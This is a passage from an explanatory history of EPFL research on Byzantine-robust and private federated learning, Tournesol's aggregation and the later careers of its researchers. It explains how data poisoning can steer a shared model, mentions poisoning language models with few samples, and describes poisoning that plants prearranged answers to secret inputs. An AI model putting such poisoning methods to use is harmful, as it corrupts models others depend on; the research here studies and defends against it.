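Critics had objected that Byzantine workers are unrealistic. If a company owns the machines, an attacker can't make them send false gradients, but can still feed them bad data through fake accounts or reviews, which is called data poisoning. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, including Hoang, proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that in one setting data poisoning can do as much harm as false gradients.

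The setting is personalised federated learning, in which users keep their data on their own devices. Each user has a personal model, and a shared model links them. Suppose the shared model is the average of ten personal models, one belonging to an attacker and nine to honest users with so much data that their models stay at 1. To move the shared model to 3, the attacker needs a personal model of 21, since (9 × 1 + 21)/10 = 3. The attacker can get it by supplying a large amount of data that fits 21, without sending any false gradients.

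The general proof follows the same steps. If a stream of false gradients settles down, there is a fixed personal model that would have the same effect, and the attacker can then create data that teaches the system this model. The result requires four assumptions:

- The error surfaces are convex (bowl-shaped), which excludes most neural networks.
- Any user who supplies enough data gets the personal model they want, whatever the others do.
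- The false gradients converge instead of changing forever.
- The attacker can supply as much data as the attack needs.

The second assumption makes the attack possible, but Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that it is desirable, because without it honest users would have little reason to take part. They found a simple partial defence, which is to limit how much each personal model can influence the shared one. In the example, the attacker could then no longer move the average to any value they chose.

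Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues wrote in *A Case for Byzantine Machine Learning* (2024) that the practical importance of the Byzantine model for realistic faults "remains unclear", though they pointed to cases in which its defences are optimal even if attackers can only poison data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) found that Byzantine failures hurt a model's performance on new data more than poisoning does, so the two threats are equivalent only in the narrower sense of the 2022 theorem.

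### Adding privacy

Federated learning keeps the raw data on each device, but whoever runs the server can sometimes reconstruct the data from the gradients. The usual protection is differential privacy, in which each device adds random noise to its gradients before sending them. Changing one record can then change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The noise also spreads the honest gradients apart, which makes Byzantine ones harder to spot.

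A 2021 paper from the lab had suggested that combining privacy with robustness would be impractical. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the actual cost. If each worker has m data points and the model has d parameters, the error is at least about

d/(ε²nm²) + f/(ε²nm²) + fG²/n.

The first term is the error due to privacy, the middle term is the extra error from having both privacy and robustness, and the last is the error due to robustness. The middle term is only f/d times the first, or a hundred-thousandth of it with ten Byzantine workers and a million parameters. Privacy and robustness therefore do conflict, but the conflict can be small if the server uses a suitable aggregation rule. If the server takes a median for each parameter, the middle term in the known guarantee is d times larger. The rule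 that Allouah and colleagues used avoids this, but its computing time grows exponentially with f.

Privacy by itself still greatly reduces accuracy, because every worker has to add noise to hide its data from the server. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan's *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) reduced this loss with an algorithm called CafCor. Each pair of workers uses a shared secret to generate the same random noise, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. If two workers have gradients 3 and 5 and share the noise 40, they send 43 and −35. The server learns little from either number, but their sum is still 8. Workers also add a little independent noise, in case Byzantine workers reveal their secrets to the server.

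The noise no longer cancels exactly if the server drops or down-weights a worker, so CafCor also needs a careful aggregation rule. The rule finds the direction in which the messages differ most, reduces the weight of the messages that cause the difference, and repeats. It then keeps the weighted average with the smallest spread. The rule is much faster than the 2023 one. With 100 workers, five of them Byzantine, the privacy error is about six times as large as with a fully trusted server, ignoring constants, and would be about 100 times as large without shared secrets.

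In tests with those numbers, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothes, the same as ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers. Ordinary training without a trusted server struggled to exceed 30%. However, ε was at least 26.4, and e^26.4 is about 290 billion, so the formal privacy guarantee was very weak, even though it covered a worker's whole dataset rather than one record. CafCor beat other methods at the same ε, but the tests don't show that it can combine useful accuracy with strong privacy.

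### "On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models"

In September 2022 El Mhamdi, Hoang and five members of the lab applied these results to large AI models. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *SoK*, argued that such models can't be highly accurate and also secure and private. A 2023 version, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, added Rouault as an author. The argument has five premises, which have held up unevenly:

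- **Accuracy requires huge models that memorise their data.** Models do memorise some of their training text, but size matters less than the paper suggested. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat a model four times its size. Even so, 70 billion is far more than the number of users, and the paper's privacy bound becomes severe when parameters outnumber users.
- **Only users can supply enough data.** All books together contain about 10¹³ words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ in a decade. Developers now also use filtered, licensed and model-generated text, which weakens this premise, though they still rely heavily on the web.
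- **Users differ widely.** Asked to complete "the greatest tennis player is", they will give different names. This is clearly true, but a language model can give different answers in different contexts and doesn't have to average them.
- **Some data is private and some is malicious.** Facebook removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. Later evidence supports the concern about malicious data. Bareilles and colleagues cite 2025 work in which attackers poisoned language models with a nearly constant number of samples.
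- **Secure training is at least as hard as securely estimating an average.** This is true of a method that must work for every learning problem, since estimating an average is one of them. It doesn't follow that training a particular language model is as hard as the worst case.

For the last step, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the same reasoning as in the hospital example. They find that if one user in a thousand is malicious and a model has 10¹² parameters, the squared error of the estimated average can't be guaranteed to fall below about a million, which corresponds to an error of about 1,000. The honest vectors in this calculation may have a length of a million, so that error would be 0.1% of their length. It could still be dangerous if an attacker concentrated it in a few important parameters.

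The paper makes a good case that nobody can guarantee the security of a model trained on unverified data from very different people. "Impossible" is too strong for the models themselves, because the bounds describe worst cases and the link to language models is an analogy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also criticised companies for weak privacy settings, such as Apple's ε of 14, but the tests of CafCor, which Guerraoui and Stephan also worked on, used even higher values of ε. The 2022 abstract ended with a call to slow the race for larger models, and the 2023 version called for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

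### A book, a software library and practical use

Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot summarised the field in a 2023 survey, "Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer", and in a 2024 book, *Robust Machine Learning: Distributed Methods for Safe AI*, which covers the main results and open problems.

The lab also turned its methods into software with *ByzFL*, a free Python library for simulating federated learning under attack (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025). Users choose the number of Byzantine workers, how much the honest workers' data differs, the attacks and the aggregation rule. The library can also tune some attacks to push the rule's output as far as possible from the honest average. EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted Data* (2025) explains the defence with an example of four temperature sensors that read 6, 7, 9 and −20 degrees. Their average is 0.5, but dropping the highest and lowest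 readings gives an average of 6.5.

For each attack, ByzFL records the model's best accuracy at any point in training, then reports the lowest of these figures. This stops researchers from presenting only the attacks that their rule handles well. But a model that reaches 90% and then collapses still scores 90% for that attack. The result also covers only the attacks that the user selected, so a good score doesn't prove that a system will withstand an unknown attack.

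There is little public evidence that anyone uses these methods outside research. Federated learning itself is in commercial use, and Google researchers reported in 2018 that they had used it to train models for phone keyboards. But ByzFL is a research tool, and the "practitioners" who Bareilles and colleagues say prefer Multi-Krum are mostly other researchers.

Guerraoui told EPFL in April 2025 that AI was not ready for medicine, transport or other critical uses, and that it might take some big accidents before the public and politicians understood this. He said the biggest challenge was to get from "an animal circus to the real world", and suggested that Switzerland could certify safe systems. His concern is the lack of guarantees against bad data, which high average accuracy would not resolve. He also said that, after a decade of theory, his team had shown that trustworthy AI is possible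 without trusting any single source of data. This claim is consistent with the impossible-security paper only if most sources are honest and their data does not differ too much, as the breakdown point requires.

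## Where did the members go afterwards?

Most of the lab's researchers on robust machine learning have left EPFL, but few have stopped working on the subject. El Mhamdi, Gupta, Pinot and Allouah do research at universities, Hoang runs a non-profit project, and Rouault co-founded a software company. Several others joined large companies, where it is harder to tell what they work on.

### El Mhamdi and Google

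El Mhamdi had a post at École Polytechnique, near Paris, by 2021. Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi* describes him as an assistant professor there and a research scientist at Google, but he left Google in February 2023.

In Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report from that April, he said he left because Google refused to confront ethical problems with AI. According to him, Google also questioned his working on the impossible-security paper under its name. He could have gone through a process to defend the work, but he offered instead to drop the Google affiliation and sign as an academic. To stay at Google, he said, "you have to serve the system and not contradict it".

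Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. It did not comment on El Mhamdi's case, so his account is the only one. Even by his account, Google did not block the paper or dismiss him. Employees also told Bloomberg that research papers were one of the few things Google always put through an ethics review, so questions about a paper were not unusual in themselves.

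His wider complaint has more support. Bloomberg, drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former employees, reported that Google's head of AI governance overruled a risk evaluation's conclusion that the chatbot Bard was not ready, shortly before its launch in March 2023. She replied that she had passed the evaluation to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead.

El Mhamdi has kept working on the lab's questions since then. The research portal of IP Paris, the group of schools that includes École Polytechnique, lists a December 2025 paper with Wassim Bouaziz and Nicolas Usunier, "Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning". It shows how to turn false gradients into poisoned data for neural networks, which the lab's 2022 equivalence theorem did not cover. "Data Taggants" (2025), by the same three researchers, describes a harmless use of poisoning. A dataset's owner slightly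 alters some of the data so that a model trained on it gives prearranged answers to secret test inputs. If someone else's model gives those answers, the owner has evidence that it was trained on the dataset.

In a 2026 book chapter, he and three co-authors return to the robustness of brain-like networks, a subject close to his first work with Guerraoui. He also wrote a 2025 position paper against treating artificial general intelligence as the main goal of AI research, with fifteen others including Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2021.

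### Videos and books for the public

Guerraoui and his group also taught science to people outside the university. Guerraoui and El Mhamdi started Wandida, a library of short scientific summaries, and Guerraoui and Hoang started ZettaBytes, which explains computer science to a general audience.

Hoang had the most experience with this kind of work. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, he earned his doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal and worked at MIT before EPFL, and his YouTube channel, Science4All, has more than 220,000 subscribers. He wrote two popular books with colleagues from the lab. *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019), with El Mhamdi, argues that algorithms that spread information to millions of people will do unintended harm unless society invests heavily in making them beneficial. *Turing à la plage* (2020), with Guerraoui, is a light introduction to artificial intelligence.

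### Tournesol

Hoang put the argument of the first book into practice with Tournesol (French for "sunflower"), a website on which volunteers judge YouTube videos. The project began while he was still at EPFL. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, including El Mhamdi, Rouault and Maurer, set out the idea in *Tournesol* (2021). They argued that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted", and that no aggregation rule can help if most of the data is malicious. They wanted to collect a public set of trustworthy human judgments that others could use to train recommendation systems.

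A user picks two videos and moves a slider to show which one Tournesol should recommend more widely, and by how much. The 2021 version also had nine optional questions about qualities such as reliability and clarity. Comparisons avoid the problem that three stars from a strict user may mean the same as five from a generous one.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that has computed Tournesol's scores since September 2023. The software computes a separate list of scores from each user's comparisons, using a method that Farhadkhani and Hoang helped to develop. If a user changes their comparisons in favour of a video, its score on their list cannot fall. The software then puts all the lists on a common scale and combines them.

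The last step draws on Byzantine machine learning. A plain average would let one user set a video's score, just as one Byzantine worker can set the average gradient. Tournesol instead follows the principle of "one contributor, one unit force". In simplified form, each user pulls the video's score towards their own with a fixed strength, however far apart the two are. Another pull draws the score towards zero and gets stronger as the score moves away from zero.

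If this second pull has strength 1 when the score is 1, strength 2 when it is 2, and so on, a single user who gives the video 1,000 can raise its score only to 1, where the two pulls are equal. However many others have voted, one more user with a full vote can't move the score by more than 1. A user who wants a score of 10 gains nothing by asking for 1,000, because the user's pull is no stronger.

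The geometric median, an aggregation rule the lab analysed, works in much the same way, because it is the point where equal pulls towards all the gradients cancel out. Krum would be a poor choice for Tournesol because it would pick one person's opinions and ignore everyone else's, whereas with fixed pulls someone with unusual taste counts as much as anyone else.

### Fake accounts

This protection depends on how many votes an attacker has. The lab's theorems assume that at most f of n machines are Byzantine, but on an open website one person can create thousands of accounts. So Tournesol assigns each user a level of trust before it combines the scores.

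A user with an email address from an organisation that carefully controls its accounts, such as the World Health Organization, gets a trust score of 1. An address from a free email provider gives no trust, because anyone can open many such accounts. Trusted users can also vouch for others. A user with a trust score of 1 who vouches for k accounts gives each 0.8/(5 + k). One account would get about 0.13, while 100 accounts would get less than 0.01 each, or 0.76 in total. If those accounts were fake, they could vouch for more fake accounts, but Hoang and colleagues proved that the total trust from one user's vouching is at most four times that user's own.

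Tournesol's users asked for untrusted accounts to count too, so Tournesol gives these accounts a limited number of votes to share on each video. The limit is 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of the users who rated it. If 30 fully trusted users and 1,000 fake accounts with no trust publicly rate the same video, the fake accounts share 2 + 3 = 5 votes. Each has 0.005 of a vote, and together they have a seventh of the total. An attacker has more influence on a video that no trusted user has rated, because the fake accounts still get two votes and no trusted votes counter them. The pull towards zero limits how far they can move the score.

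Tournesol also has to put the users' lists on a common scale, because someone who has compared only excellent videos has no way to show that they are all excellent. It does this by adapting Mehestan, a method that Allouah, Guerraoui, Hoang and Oscar Villemaud designed for this purpose. The full version was too slow for Tournesol's small server, so the site uses up to 100 of its most active users with enough trust as a reference for everyone else. Robust medians limit how much any one of these users can influence the scale.

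The software is weaker on privacy. Users can hide their ratings of a video, which halves the weight of their vote on it. But the published scores have no differential privacy, so someone who watches them change might learn something about a hidden rating.

By September 2024 Tournesol had more than 10,000 active users, who had made 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, or fewer than 20 comparisons per user and about 11 per video. It is a useful public dataset and a rare test of robust aggregation with real people, but it is far too small to be the foundation for "any safe and ethical large-scale algorithm", which was the hope in the 2021 paper. Its users are also volunteers, and the trusted ones often have an email address from a university or another institution, so limiting each person's influence would not correct a bias that most of them share.

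Hoang still leads the project. In early 2026, he called for heavy investment in alternatives to the large platforms, including Tournesol, in *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*. His best evidence was an experiment in which researchers reordered people's feeds on X for a week. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts changed how they felt about their political opponents by about as much as three years of ordinary change in the United States. This is good evidence that the order of posts matters, but it doesn't show that Tournesol's order would be better for people.

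### Calicarpa

Rouault is the chief technology officer of Calicarpa, which he co-founded in 2023. According to *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*, his speaker biography for the Swiss Cyber Storm security conference, he develops distributed software there that combines information security with machine learning.

The other founders are probably Hoang and El Mhamdi. Hoang gave Calicarpa as one of his affiliations in 2024, and OnlineInfo.ch's *Calicarpa Sàrl* (2026), an extract of Swiss company records, gives the company's address as care of El Mhamdi in Ecublens, next to EPFL. The company was active in May 2026, with a capital of 21,000 Swiss francs. Its stated purpose is broad and includes consulting, training, software development and events. Neither source names a product, so it is unclear whether Calicarpa sells anything that uses the lab's aggregation rules.

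### Gupta, Pinot, Allouah and Farhadkhani

Nirupam Gupta came to Byzantine machine learning from another group. He earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at the University of Maryland, then worked at Georgetown University with Nitin Vaidya, whose earlier work the Krum preprint credits. He joined the lab in 2021 and helped supervise Farhadkhani, Allouah and Stephan.

In September 2024 Gupta became a tenure-track assistant professor at the University of Copenhagen. The university's *New Faces at DIKU in August and September 2024* (2024) describes his planned research as distributed learning that is robust to Byzantine faults and protects privacy, with uses in healthcare, finance and media recommendation. The university's undated staff list, *Employees in the Machine Learning Section*, lists him in the same post.

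Rafael Pinot is at Sorbonne Université in Paris. The university's AI centre, SCAI, lists him on the five-person team of its responsible AI initiative, which covers research, teaching and public events. He still works on robust learning and co-wrote ByzFL in 2025. In another 2025 paper, he returned to the subject of his 2020 doctoral thesis, whether adding randomness to a classifier protects it against adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

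Youssef Allouah is a postdoc at Stanford, where he also did research during his doctorate. According to Stanford's computer science directory, he works with Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research group. Besides privacy and robustness, Allouah now studies unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. He probably moved in 2025, the year of the latest papers and awards on Guerraoui's page.

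Sadegh Farhadkhani's current position is unclear. He still calls himself a fourth-year doctoral student on his *About me* page, where the newest paper dates from July 2024. Guerraoui's list of former doctoral students does not include him.

The group lists authors alphabetically, so Farhadkhani's page is a more useful guide to who did what at the lab. Gupta and Pinot started the project that became the 2022 paper on momentum. At a group meeting, Farhadkhani noticed that a different definition of robustness would make their approach more general, and he then proved that almost all existing rules satisfied it. He credits Allouah with most of the work on nearest-neighbour mixing, which began with a discussion between the two of them.

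### Other former members

Two lists cover most of the others. One is Guerraoui's, which is undated but includes awards from 2025. The other is on the lab's EPFL team page, as of November 2025.

| Former member | Guerraoui's list (2025 or later) | EPFL's list (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| John Stephan | Huawei | Still a student |
| Georgios Damaskinos | Meta | Meta |
| Arsany Guirguis | Bloomberg | Bloomberg |
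| Alexandre Maurer | Not listed | Professor at UM6P, a university in Morocco |
| Dan Alistarh | IST Austria, near Vienna | IST Austria, near Vienna |

EPFL's list seems to be the older one, whatever the date of the page, since it also lists Allouah as a student. The two lists disagree about several other people. Guerraoui's list places Karolos Antoniadis at Meta, while EPFL's places him at Informal Systems. Nikola Knežević is at IBM on one list and IMC Trading on the other. Guerraoui's list includes Tudor David twice, with different employers. Both lists are better evidence that someone once took a job than that they still have it.

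It is also hard to tell from their employers alone whether Stephan, Damaskinos or Guirguis still works on robust machine learning. Maurer kept working on it for a time after he left, and wrote a paper on resilient distributed learning with Gupta, Pinot and others in 2022. Alistarh finished his doctorate before the lab turned to machine learning, and he took up the subject elsewhere. He co-wrote "Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent" in 2018, but he is better known for making large models smaller and faster to run.

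Many of the lab's other graduates never worked on AI safety. At least six people on Guerraoui's list went to companies that develop blockchain technology, including Chainlink Labs, Mysten Labs and Protocol Labs. One of them, Marko Vukolić, co-wrote "The Next 700 BFT Protocols". Many blockchains rely on BFT protocols, so these jobs are close to the lab's original subject.
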